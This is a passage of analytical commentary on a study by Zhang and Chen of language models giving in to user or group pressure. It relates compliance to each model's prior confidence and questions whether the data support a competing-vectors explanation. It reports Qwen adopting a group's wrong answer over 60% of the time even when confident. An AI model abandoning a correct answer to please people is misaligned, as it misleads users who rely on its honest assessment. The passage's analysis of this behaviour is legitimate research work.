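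Zhang and Chen have one result that avoids the circularity in S and I. They measured each model's confidence on the neutral prompt, as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, and compared it with compliance under pressure. Compliance fell as confidence rose. InternLM3 almost never gave in once the difference exceeded 0.6, and Llama gave in to a single user about 20% of the time at a difference of 0.8. (InternLM3's curve also covers negative values, where the model preferred the wrong answer before any pressure, and compliance there doesn't override any knowledge.)

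Random changes to the logits would also overturn uncertain answers more often, so the downward trend alone is weak evidence for competing signals. Qwen's behaviour is harder to attribute to small random changes, because it gave in to aggressive group pressure more than 60% of the time even when the difference was close to 1. At a difference of 0.99, the correct answer leads the wrong one by at least 5.3 in log-odds, so the cue must have caused a very large shift. Zhang and Chen's data therefore support the claim that a confident model can still adopt a group's wrong answer, but they don't establish that this happens because one vector overpowers another.
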